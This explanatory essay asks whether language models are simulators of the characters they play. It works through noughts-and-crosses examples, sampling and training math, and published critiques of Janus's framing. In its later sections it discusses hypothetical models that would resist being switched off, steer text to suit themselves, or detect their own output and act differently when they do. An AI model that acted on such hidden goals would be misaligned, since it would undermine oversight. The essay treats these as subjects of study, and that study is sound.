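# Language Models as Simulators of Game-Playing Agents

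## What happens when a language model is asked to play noughts and crosses?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People mostly use these programs for questions, drafts and computer code, but they will also play games in text. If a user proposes noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the program's replies read like those of someone trying to win. It takes a side, names its squares, blocks at least some of the user's threats and congratulates the winner.

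In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed the simulator view of such behaviour, in which the player is a character in the text and the model is the process that generates the text. The player may therefore have a goal that the model lacks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed the idea further. Whether this view is right depends on how a model produces a move, and noughts and crosses is small enough to show nearly every step of that process.

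### From the request to a move

Suppose a user types, "Let's play noughts and crosses. Number the squares 1 to 9. You're O, and I take 5." The chat software adds this to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it predicts what comes next. The context usually contains other text too. As Shanahan and colleagues describe, developers put a prompt before the conversation that sets the scene and describes the part the program is to play. The software also adds cues that mark who is speaking, and removes them before the user sees the reply.

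The network works on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the context, the network returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary. In symbols, it computes

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

where w₁ … wₙ is the context and wₙ₊₁ is a candidate for the next token. Nothing in this formula singles out moves in a game. After the words "I'll take square", the token "2" has some probability, and so do "7", "the" and "banana", though the last of these has very little.

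The software then samples one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run yields one token, so even a reply as short as "I'll take square 2" needs several runs. Generation stops when the software draws a special token that marks the end of the turn. When the user answers "1", the software appends that too, and the loop resumes with a context that now holds the request, O's first move and X's second.

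The network's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed throughout the game, so only the context carries information from one move to the next. In a plain chat, the only record of the board is the transcript. Researchers who test models on games usually supply a board. In *LLMArena* (2024), a set of game environments for language models, a program writes out the current board and the legal moves at each turn. The prompt in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) opens by describing an expert player, shows the board with a number in each empty square, and requires a written "thought" before the "best_move". The order matters because the thought is already in the context when the software samples the number of the square, so the probabilities depend on it.

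The software can adjust the network's probabilities before drawing a token. Barolo describes the usual adjustment, called temperature. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature T below 1 favours the more likely tokens, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At the low extreme, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token.

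### Where the probabilities come from

Training starts from an enormous collection of text. At each point in a document the network assigns its probabilities, and the training program looks up the one it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the log loss:

loss = −log P(the token that came next | the context).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. Barolo describes this penalty as the model's surprise at the next token. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

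During pretraining, the next token always comes from the document, whatever the network predicted. Robert Kralisch, an independent AI safety researcher, points out in *Interview with Robert Kralisch on Simulators* that models therefore get no practice in reading their own output, which makes up a good part of the context in a chat. In noughts and crosses, for example, O's second move depends on a transcript that includes O's first move, which was randomly sampled from the model's predictions.

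Training on log loss therefore also sets no standard of good play. The training text includes strategy guides, but also children's stories and forum posts by people who lost. When a document records a blunder, the model is trained to predict that blunder.

Researchers call the product of this stage a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Other objectives exist, but *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to next-token prediction, still describes it as dominant. A base model that receives the user's request may continue it with a reply from O. It could just as easily write both players' moves to the end of the game, or turn the request into the first post of a forum thread about rainy afternoons. Kralisch says that a base model is hard to steer because it simply continues any text it gets.

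*Implications of Simulators* reports a small test that gives some idea of how easily the text can leave a scene. In the test, a base version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continued an unfinished story about a board meeting. When the story broke off after an ordinary remark or gesture, 48 of 50 continuations stayed with the meeting. When a board member had just done something bizarre, such as swapping his shoes under the table, 20 of 50 left the meeting within 256 tokens, for example by turning to unrelated jokes or a moral for the story. This is one person's experiment on an old model, and *Implications of Simulators* expresses little confidence in its wider theory. But anyone who wants a base model to finish a game has to allow for the chance that the text will stop being about the game.

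Commercial chat programs avoid most of this through post-training, further training that makes a base model behave as an assistant or succeed at tasks. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models, notes that the first part of post-training is often more next-token prediction, on texts in which an instruction precedes a suitable answer. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces outputs, something scores them or their results, and the training program makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score follows people's preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics and code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, describes the verifiable kind as using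 a program instead of a learned judge to score outputs. Noughts and crosses would suit this method, since a few lines of code can determine who won.

Real models combine these methods in different ways. The developers of OLMo 2 7B, one of the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), applied fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One version of its successor, OLMo 3 7B, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now also go through "midtraining" between base training and post-training. The paper's own midtraining data includes a small share of records of AI systems carrying out tasks. A network may therefore have learned to predict the transcripts of AI assistants before anyone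 trains it to be one.

In a game of noughts and crosses, the visible result of post-training is the assistant character, the helpful persona that speaks by default in a chat. The assistant names one square, perhaps adds a friendly remark, and leaves the next move to the user.

### One position, two players

After the moves so far, X holds 5 and 1, O holds 2, and it is O's turn:

```
 X | O | 3
---+---+---
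 4 | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9
```

X threatens to complete the diagonal 1–5–9, so O must block at 9. (The block only postpones defeat if X is alert. X can reply at 4, threatening both 6 and 7, and O can stop just one of them. O's real mistake was the first move, at 2.)

Now suppose the context contains one more sentence, which describes O either as a careful player who checks every line before moving or as a small child who puts her mark wherever there is room. The following probabilities are invented for illustration and cover only the six legal moves. A real model would also give some probability to other words and to squares that are already full.

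| O's next square | Context describes a careful player | Context describes a small child |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (the block) | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 3, 4, 6, 7 or 8 (each) | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Both columns use the same network with the same weights, and only the input text differs. Over a hundred runs, sampling would produce the blocking move about ninety times for the careful player and about twenty-five times for the child.

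Log loss explains why training would produce a second column. Suppose that small children in the training text play 9 in a quarter of such positions and spread their other moves evenly. The average penalty per move is then about 1.77 if the network predicts the child's column for them, and about 2.96 if it predicts the careful player's column. The second figure is higher because the careful player's column gives moves such as 3 and 7 a probability of only 0.02, so the penalty is 3.91 each time a child plays one of them. A network that predicted the best move for everyone would predict the text poorly, because many of the players in it play badly.

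An anecdote about a real model illustrates the same kind of change as the invented numbers. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells Janus's story of a user who asked a GPT model a question and got a stupid answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart answer. The user had changed the prompt's wording without changing the model's weights. A single story cannot show how large or reliable the effect is, and this one involves a question rather than a game.

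The skill that a user sees in O also depends partly on the sampling settings, which are separate from O's description. Under greedy decoding, the small child would never miss the block, since its probability of 0.25 is still higher than the 0.15 for each other move. At a temperature of 2, the careful player's probability of blocking would drop from 0.90 to about 0.57, and she would begin to look careless.

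The same network can play either X or O. The prompt in *LLMArena* has a slot for the player's mark, which the program fills with either "X" or "O". In the position above, the user could wait for O to block at 9 and then propose to swap sides. The network would then supply probabilities for X's move. If the context described a strong player, much of the probability should fall on 4 and 7, the squares that let X force a win. The user could also ask the network to generate moves for both sides until the game ends.

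Or the user could ask for a story in which a boy called Tom, playing O, overlooks his sister's diagonal. However capable the model is, it is then unlikely to have Tom block at square 9, because the story requires him to miss the threat. Tom might play 3 instead, letting his sister win at 9. That is about as badly as O can play, but it fits the user's request.

### What the word "agent" means

We naturally call the careful O an agent and say that she took square 9 to stop X, but "agent" has several meanings, and some are so broad that they apply too easily. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, models an agent as a language model together with its context and its tools. In that engineering sense, a chat program with a calculator attached is an agent, however it uses the calculator. Shanahan and colleagues mention an older usage in artificial intelligence,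 where an agent is software that takes in observations from an environment and acts on it in a closed loop, which would include a noughts-and-crosses program from the 1950s.

Questions about goals need a stricter definition of "agent". From here on, the term means something whose behaviour is well explained by its choosing actions to further a goal. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one explains a thing's behaviour by treating it as an attempt to achieve an objective.

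*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into something an experimenter could check. It proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. Its example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideally suited to reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices for profit would change them if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

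The same test works for noughts and crosses. Suppose the user announces, just before O's turn, that three in a row now loses. X must now avoid square 9, so an O who chooses moves for their effect on the result has good reason to leave it empty. An O who plays 9 because people generally play there in this position will still play it. Under the ordinary rules both play 9, so a single correct block proves little about how the move was chosen. It could come from an assessment of the threat, from a transcript that the network had in effect memorised, or from a one-in-six guess.

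"Well explained" is a matter of degree, and other definitions draw the line elsewhere. *Agents Tools and Simulators* calls something an agent if its behaviour can be compressed into its consequences, meaning that one can predict what it will do from the outcome it brings about. Water flowing downhill nearly satisfies this, but the paper excludes it because water takes no steps as a means to an end. The paper also accepts that even human beings are impure agents, since much of what people do can't be summarised this way. That drawback seems tolerable, given that the definition does not depend on what the thing is made of. It leaves open what to apply it to. In a chat about noughts and crosses, the candidates include the network, the network together with the sampling loop, the assistant character, and the player O.

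### A game with open rules

Noughts and crosses is a convenient example partly because so little can happen in it. Much more can happen in Conquer Europe, a game invented here as a second illustration. The user starts with a paragraph saying that the year is 1700 and the user rules France. It asks the model to write the part of Austria's ruler, who wants the continent just as much, and also to act as referee and report whatever else happens in the world.

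On the first turn the user, playing France, sends 20,000 men towards Milan and offers Austria a truce until spring. The reply contains a letter from Vienna accepting the truce, a ruling that France has lost 3,000 men to snow in the Alpine passes, and news of bread riots in Lyon. One network generates all of this in one loop, a token at a time, the same way it produces a move such as "I'll take square 2". Readers will attribute the letter to a rival, the ruling to a referee and the riots to bad luck, but the software has no separate parts for these roles.

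Games of this sort also exist in practice. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes quantitative wargames, which have discrete types of moves, from qualitative ones, in which players respond in their own words. It presents Snow Globe, a system for qualitative wargames in which AI, people or both can handle any stage, from preparing the scenario to analysing the game afterwards. Conquer Europe is also qualitative, and the model handles everything except the user's part.

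Noughts and crosses differs from Conquer Europe first in its rules. It has eight winning lines, which anyone can check, and if O claims square 5, the user can object that X is already there. In Conquer Europe, nobody wrote down beforehand what snow does to an army. The army loses 3,000 men once the referee's sentence saying so enters the context, and the network that produced that sentence also writes the ruler who benefits from the loss. Conquer Europe also has no move that every competent observer would call forced, as square 9 is in noughts and crosses. The board game Diplomacy lies somewhere in between. Its players bargain in private over a map of Europe before the First World War, but they move on fixed territories, and written rules decide every battle.

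The second contrast is in what the players can see. Everything relevant in noughts and crosses is on the board, so X can answer O's threats without any theory of O's intentions. But the truce depends on intentions that the other players can't see. A reader will assume that the ruler of Austria either intends to keep the truce or is waiting for the passes to clear so she can attack. She could send the same gracious letter in both cases, and the transcript doesn't record which intention she has.

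## How does the simulator differ from the character it simulates?

When a language model writes a letter as the ruler of Austria, the ruler may be planning to break her truce, but it doesn't follow that the model is planning anything. Similarly, a novelist can write a poisoner's letters without intending to poison anyone. The comparison is imperfect because a novelist is a person with goals, and people disagree about whether anything in a language model corresponds to the novelist.

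The idea that a language model differs from the characters it produces is older than the use of the word "simulator" for such models. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020) gave nine philosophers' reactions to GPT-3 soon after OpenAI released it. David Chalmers thought the model did not look much like an agent, since it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them, and suggested that we should perhaps look for agency in the systems it drives. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave the example of a prompt that introduces Sarah, who likes science. The model continues as Sarah and speaks well of science. If the prompt instead introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, the model continues as Bob and speaks badly of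 it. Many people wrote the training data, and Askell saw no coherent identity or set of beliefs that the model kept across contexts.

The terms "simulator" and "simulacrum" come from Janus's 2022 essay. A simulator is a predictive model that someone runs to generate text, and a simulacrum is anything the text depicts, including rocks and weather as well as people. Janus argued that older thinking about AI didn't need separate terms because the trained system was also the agent. For example, a program that learns Go by reinforcement learning is itself the Go player. With GPT-3, Janus argued, the trained network and the agent that seems to act are different things.

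Shanahan and colleagues add that the simulator is stronger than its characters in one way and weaker in another. It can produce all of them, and none of them exists without it. But a character can at least appear to have beliefs and goals, whereas the simulator, in their view, has none, not even simulated ones. (Janus later described their paper as presenting the same ideas again, so it is hardly independent support.)

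In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) uses "agent model" to mean a model of an agent, as a climate model is a model of the climate. People wrote the training text to achieve things in the world, and although a language model is trained only on their documents, Andreas argues that it can infer properties of the agent who probably produced the text so far. Its representations of those properties can then shape what it generates, much as a writer's intentions shape what they write. This is a claim about what the network represents internally, which Janus's distinction doesn't require. Andreas also calls the models of 2022 error-prone.

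Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish the simulator from its characters in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. Their example is a story that a base version of the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks, Lindsey and Olah consider it sensible to discuss what Linda and David want, but warn that it may be fraught to discuss the network in the same terms. The first claim is hard to dispute, because the story makes no sense unless David wants the job. Nobody thinks the network wants it.

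### A law and the things it governs

Janus explains the relation between simulator and character by analogy with physics. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student, not to those laws. Another student may answer the same question correctly under the same laws.

Janus also uses Conway's Game of Life, whose law is only a few lines long. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Some starting patterns produce a glider, a five-cell shape that travels diagonally across the grid, although nothing in the law refers to gliders or travel.

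For a language model, the text so far corresponds to the grid, and adding one token is a step of time:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ followed by w, with w drawn from P(w | sₜ),

where sₜ is the text after t steps. The careful O who blocks and the small child who misses the block are then like the two students. To ask how well "the model" plays noughts and crosses is a bit like asking how well physics does in exams, because the answer depends on which player the context sets up.

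The formula is less informative than it looks, because any random process takes this form if its "state" includes its entire history. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in the comments on his post *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*. Physical states are useful because they let us ignore the past. If an astronomer knows where the planets are and how they are moving, last year's positions add nothing. But in text, anything still in the context may matter.

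Janus acknowledges other differences. A physical state is complete, but a page of text leaves most of the situation open. A real Austrian army in 1700 had a size whether or not anyone recorded it, while the army in Conquer Europe has no definite size until some sentence gives or implies one. The network therefore has to treat the context as partial evidence about what is going on and what will probably come next. A planet's motion, by contrast, does not depend on which solar system it is probably in. The training text is also a limited sample, so several "laws" might predict it equally well but give different predictions for unfamiliar text.

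Janus also warns against concluding from the exam example that all knowledge belongs to the characters. The essay leaves the explanation for a sequel, but one problem is that a character made of a few pages of text gets nearly everything it knows from the simulator. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, and none of it is in the laws of physics. But the ruler of Austria may write that the passes will close in November when nobody has mentioned this in the game. That knowledge comes from the network's weights, which correspond to the laws of physics in the analogy.

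### Why a base model is not the player

A base model will write X's moves as readily as O's. This alone is weak evidence that the model isn't an agent, because AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, also plays either side, and it is about as clear a case of an artificial agent as there is. But AlphaZero always plays to win, while a base model will also write Tom, who loses to his sister because the plot requires it. In the comments on Janus's essay, one defender illustrated the difference by pointing out that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen chess game and have it continue like him.

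A base model can also stop simulating a game before it ends. A player who wants to win has a reason to keep playing, but if the text turns into a forum thread, O disappears mid-game, and nothing in the model's training favors bringing her back. Janus observes that simulated agents can disappear whenever the scene changes, and that the model would just as readily put obstacles in a character's way. In Conquer Europe, for example, the model that generates the ruler's ambitions may also generate an avalanche that buries her army.

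Such behaviour counts against identifying the model with O, but the model could still have some other goal to which this game is irrelevant. Here the training matters more. Pretraining reduces the log loss on documents that already exist. If the network gives "attack" a high probability at one point, the next line is the same as it would have been anyway. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the network's weights, θ, to increase

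J(θ) = the average of R(text) over texts sampled from P_θ,

where R is the score and P_θ stands for the network's probabilities with those weights. Now the network itself produces the text, so a token can earn reward through what it leads to several moves later. If R depended on who won, O's poor opening at square 2 would become less likely after X's victory. The log loss contains no such link between a token and its consequences. As Janus puts it, training on prediction judges the output directly, whatever it might bring about.

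Janus mentions a complication, which the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes also raises in a post criticizing the simulator framing. The network's calculations at early points in a document remain available at later points, and training adjusts them to help with the later predictions too. A base model processing the start of a game may therefore compute something that is useful only at move five. Barnes guesses that this has little effect on the tokens it predicts early on. In any case, preparing to predict later text is different from influencing what that text will be.

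### Two rulers of Austria

Janus generalises this into the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The thesis assumes that such agents are predictable in principle. It is named after the orthogonality thesis, an older claim in AI safety that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

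Suppose one version of Conquer Europe has a ruler of Austria who wants the whole continent. In another version she has lost two sons in the last war and wants peace. It is April and the passes are clear. Suppose also that in training documents like the first version the ruler attacks at this point 80 times in 100, and in documents like the second 10 times in 100. These figures are invented. If q is the share of cases in which she attacks and p is the probability that the network gives to an attack, the average log loss is

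−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q. The best prediction is therefore 0.8 for the conqueror and 0.1 for the peacemaker. Both predictions come from the same penalty, which doesn't depend on whether war would be good for Austria.

The thesis is about what a predictor *can* simulate, not how often a given goal turns up. If most writing about rulers in 1700 is about conquerors, a prompt that doesn't mention the ruler's aims will usually produce a conqueror. Story conventions can also affect what happens to her. Janus notes that the ambitious villain ruined by hubris is a predictable pattern, so the conqueror may lose her army for narrative rather than military reasons. Janus also states the thesis on the assumption that training has given the network the objective of prediction.

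### Could the model be an agent that wants to predict?

Chalmers denied GPT-3 any apparent goal "beyond completing text", which leaves room for that one. Perhaps the model is an agent after all, and what it wants is to predict text well or to play its roles convincingly. Janus attributes a remark of this kind to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, that anyone who uses GPT for long enough comes to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing a lot of roles. (After talking to Gwern, Janus reported that Gwern's own view was more nuanced.)

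Janus considers how an agent whose goal was to predict text would behave. It would influence the text to make it easier to predict, try to get better at predicting, and try to avoid being switched off, since that would end its predicting.

An agent that wanted low prediction penalties would nudge its games towards peacemakers, because the peacemaker is more predictable than the conqueror. Even with the best possible predictions, the average penalty is about 0.50 at the conqueror's decision and 0.33 at the peacemaker's. The agent would do better still by steering towards a truce that both sides renew every spring in identical letters, since that would be even easier to predict.

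Pretraining discourages the network from skewing its predictions to steer the text. Suppose it lowers the probability of the conqueror's attack from 0.8 to 0.5 to steer towards quieter text. Its average penalty for that prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.69. The network can't make up the difference through easier predictions later, as it might if it were writing the text, because in pretraining the document continues as written. Training would therefore tend to remove the habit.

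Greenblatt points out that models generating long texts often fall into repetitive loops that would be extremely unlikely in the training data. Prediction alone may explain this, since a passage that has already repeated itself twice is likely to do so again, and a slight excess of repetition can build on itself once the model is reading its own output. Loops are also very easy to predict, so they could be taken as evidence for the agent reading and against Janus. That evidence would be stronger if a model steered towards loops from a distance and stopped when loops no longer made prediction easier. Greenblatt reports nothing like that, and isn't confident of his own interpretation of the loops.

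Other training methods might well produce an agent that wants to role-play. Janus's example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network generates samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. One such generator, which made anime pictures, always drew characters in poses that hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw and hiding them made the pictures more convincing. A text generator trained this way might steer conversations away from topics that could expose its text as generated, and Janus would be willing to call that an agent that wants to role-play accurately. The hypothesis that a model wants to role-play therefore makes its own predictions, and Janus has a reason to reject it for base models in particular, because pretraining never scores them on their own output as adversarial training does.

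Janus's answer doesn't apply to a weaker version of the reading, in which the agent cares only about predicting the current token correctly. Such an agent would never steer the text or resist being switched off, so it would behave just like a plain predictor. It is also barely an agent in the sense used here, since it chooses nothing for the sake of a later effect. We could still call it an agent, but doing so wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the probabilities.

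Janus argues from incentives, but a network might acquire a goal that its training never rewarded. Shanahan and colleagues firmly deny that any entity with its own agenda stands behind the characters. They say that even a chat program coaxed into making threats is playing another role, and that it is "role-play all the way down". Marks and colleagues are less certain, at least about assistants after post-training, and leave open how much agency, if any, lies outside the assistant character. They describe two opposing pictures. In one, the network is like a shoggoth (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) that wears the assistant as a mask for inscrutable reasons of its own. In the other, it is like an operating system on which the assistant runs.

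### Is "simulator" better than "next-token predictor"?

A comment on the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* names Habryka, Turner, Barnes and Greenblatt as critics of Janus's framing. Barnes doubts that the framing adds much to saying that the model predicts which token would come next in the training data, and she thinks it can mislead. She had come across people who imagined learning a real computer's secrets by asking an ideal model to imitate a terminal on it. But the model should predict whatever would have followed such a prompt in the training data. If the most likely source is someone who made the session up, the model should make it up too. By the same reasoning, the 3,000 men who die in the snow in Conquer Europe reflect how people write about winter campaigns and are poor evidence about the Alps.

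Some false statements by models also seem easier to explain as prediction. Barnes describes a prompt that introduces a blog post and asks what it says about the history of the field, but leaves out the post. The model answers as if it had read the post. She suspects this happens partly because many training documents lost an image or a passage in processing but still discuss it. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* describes a model that wrote reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters, although on the simulator view one might expect such characters to admit that they hadn't heard of the films.

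A defender could reply that the prompt is evidence that the film exists, at least in the character's world, so the truthful character has seen it. That is probably right, but to work it out, one has to ask what kind of document would begin like this, which is the question Barnes wanted people to ask.

Turner objects that talk of simulation can give a false sense of understanding. For example, someone might explain a statement by GPT-4 as the result of simulating a person who would say it. This explains nothing if the statement is the only evidence about the person. But the explanation is useful when the prompt describes the person in advance. If it says that O is a small child, a reader can predict, before seeing any moves, that O will miss blocks.

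The word "predictor" can mislead as well. In the discussion under *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, one commenter notes that it can obscure the difference between the model and its characters, and lead people to ask whether GPT is just an agent that wants to minimise its loss. According to a reply to Barnes, Janus was responding to people who treated GPT-3 as a traditional rational agent and to others who dismissed it as a parrot with no understanding. Calling GPT-3 a "next-token predictor" is accurate, but doesn't by itself correct either mistake.

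Greenblatt also objects that "a simulation" suggests one definite scene with definite people in it. His example is a prompt that begins like a news report from New York, in which John McCain has turned up tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimates that an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, assigned a probability of about 90 per cent to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers it was, so its probabilities had to cover many of them. One commenter replied that they had always understood simulation as covering a range of possible worlds that narrows as the text goes on. Greenblatt agreed that this was the right interpretation of Janus, but still thought it an odd use of the word.

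Habryka goes further and rejects the core thesis. For him, a simulator predicts a system by developing it forward in time, and he doubts that language models work like that. One of his examples is a document that contains a cryptographic hash followed by the text it came from. A hash is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. The writer computed the hash from the text, but the model receives the hash first, so it cannot predict the text by retracing the writer's steps. For arithmetic and difficult factual questions, Habryka expects models to do a good deal of ordinary problem-solving that need not resemble the writer's thinking. He compares this to film actors, who think about the film's historical period and about which scenes will be hard to pull off, though their characters have no such thoughts.

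Janus's defenders replied that the claim was about the text, which develops through time, and not about the inside of the network. They said each new token is one step of the simulation, and the network may compute that step in any way. One commenter proposed calling base models "behavioural" simulators, which imitate the outputs of a process, as opposed to "procedural" ones, which imitate its details. Another compared these models to GraphCast, a DeepMind system that forecasts the weather from patterns in past weather without calculating the physics of the atmosphere.

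Habryka responded that on such a weak reading, almost any system that works step by step is a simulator, including AlphaZero. One defender's rule of thumb for base models was to work out what most likely produced the text so far and predict what that source would write next. Habryka thought this merely described the training task and was about as useful as saying that AlphaZero will pick winning moves.

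That seems too harsh. Someone who knows only that AlphaZero plays to win can predict the result of its match against a beginner, even if they can't predict a single move. The rule for base models is useful in the same way, if only as the first approximation its proposer claimed. But if the claim covers only the text, it can't support conclusions about what happens inside the network. Habryka has seen people draw conclusions that don't follow from the defenders' claim, for example that base models can't be aware of their own situation, or that larger models will only be more faithful simulations of human writers and so bring almost no new risk.

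### What good prediction leaves open

The argument that a base model has no goals relies heavily on how the model was trained, and Greenblatt shows how much that training can leave undetermined. He imagines taking an ordinary language model, adding a token that never occurs in the training data, and adjusting the model so that it always gives this token a probability of 1 per cent and scales down the other probabilities. The average training loss rises by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, the chance that the new token appears at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996. What the model does after that has no effect on its training loss, because no training document contains the token. It might repeat the token for ever, or it might start playing to win on its own account.

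In another of Greenblatt's examples, a model can behave differently on its own output without predicting the training data any less accurately. Suppose that the first 30 tokens of every document are a hash of the next 30, which are random. A model might be able to check whether the two parts match but be unable to produce a matching pair. When it generates a document, the parts won't match, so it can detect that it is reading its own output. Pretraining doesn't constrain what it does then. Greenblatt grants that a perfect predictor would generate text with exactly the same distribution as the data, but no real model is perfect.

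Ordinary games might contain weaker clues. If O plays two sensible moves and then claims an occupied square because the sampling picked an unlikely token, the transcript is unlike most human games. Barnes expects errors to accumulate when current models generate long texts. She adds that later models will probably be able to recognise text written by a model, and might imitate earlier models whose output is in their training data. By the fortieth turn of Conquer Europe, the network might have shifted from predicting Austria's ruler to predicting a chatbot that plays the ruler.

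Barnes also suggests that the difference between simulator and character could disappear. A model that understood language models well might hypothesize that the text it was given came from a language model trying to predict as accurately as possible. If reasoning from this hypothesis improved its predictions, training would reinforce that reasoning. The result could be a network that pursues predictive accuracy as a goal, which is the kind of agent Janus argued against. Barnes calls this speculative and is unsure whether the gain in accuracy would be large enough to matter.

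Greenblatt's examples are artificial, and he doesn't claim that ordinary training would produce such models or that his arguments settle the matter. But the examples do show that a low log loss doesn't imply a lack of goals. Janus allowed for this by calling GPT a simulator only insofar as it had taken on its training objective. Whether a given network has goals of its own is a matter for experiment, but the distinction between the network and O doesn't depend on the answer, since the two could differ even if both had goals. One of the few direct attempts to test this, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026), notes that people typically view base models as predictors, but the model it tests is post-trained.

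## Does the simulated player have a plan or a secret in mind?

A person playing Austria in Conquer Europe would usually know, when accepting the truce, whether they meant to keep it. A simulated ruler may not have an intention yet. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chat program doesn't settle on one character at the start of a conversation. The text so far fits many characters, some better than others, and each new sentence narrows the set.

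### A weighted set of players

Shanahan and colleagues compare the program to a performer in improvised theatre, as opposed to an actor who has studied a script. They call the set of characters a "superposition", by which they mean a probability distribution over everyone who might be speaking. They describe the idea in words, but it corresponds to a standard formula:

P(w | s) = Σ P(c | s) × P(w | c, s), summed over all characters c,

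where s is the text so far and w is a candidate for the next token. P(c | s) is the weight of a character, meaning how probable that character is given the text. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability of the token if that character is speaking, and adds up the results.

In the noughts-and-crosses position where O must block at 9, the careful player blocked with probability 0.90 and the small child with probability 0.25. If the context doesn't show which of them is playing, and each has a weight of 0.5, the network should give the block a probability of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575.

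Suppose that the software happens to draw one of the other moves. The careful player fails to block with probability 0.10 and the child with probability 0.75, so by Bayes' rule the weight of the careful player becomes

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.12.

If a similar threat comes up in the next game, the chance that O blocks it is now about 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.25, or 0.33, down from 0.575 before the first miss. A second miss would lower it to 0.26, close to the child's 0.25. If O had blocked the first time, the chance would have risen to 0.76.

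So the formula predicts that blunders come in clusters. One unlucky draw makes O a worse player for the rest of the conversation, although the network is as capable as before. The effect should be small where the context leaves little doubt about what kind of player O is. If the prompt gives the careful player a weight of 0.99, one miss lowers it only to about 0.93. Post-training may protect the assistant character in a similar way. To test the prediction, an experimenter could reach the same board through two orders of moves, with O missing a threat in only one of them, and compare O's next moves. Shanahan and colleagues base their argument on how sampling works, not on an experiment of this kind.

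The formula makes predictions only if the characters stay the same from move to move, so that a blunder in one game is evidence about the next. Without that constraint, one can write any probability as a sum like this by choosing the characters to suit. The formula also doesn't imply that the network contains a separate representation of the child. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on that.

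### A different object each time

A player usually has definite traits, even when an opponent is unsure what they are. Someone playing chess against a stranger may give the stranger even odds of being any good, but the stranger has a definite level of skill. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that a simulated character's traits are not definite in this way.

The user asks the program to think of an object without naming it, then tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick something, say a kettle, and stick to it. On this view, the program only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever picking an object. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all the answers, such as a kettle. Many chat programs let the user regenerate the last reply, which means sampling it again from the same context. The program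 may then name a toaster, which fits the earlier answers just as well. If it had picked the kettle at the start, it should have named the kettle both times.

Shanahan and colleagues think the character is undecided in the same way as the object. In Conquer Europe, the user could ask the ruler whether she ever meant to keep the truce, then regenerate her reply. She might confess to treachery in one version and be deeply hurt by the question in the other, and nothing in the earlier text would show that either answer was false.

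### Testing for a hidden choice

*Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on a simpler game. The prompt asked the model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 and included a prewritten reply in which the model claimed to have done so. In separate runs, the researchers asked whether the number was 1, 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a player picks a number and answers honestly, the shares of "yes" answers for the ten numbers must add up to one.

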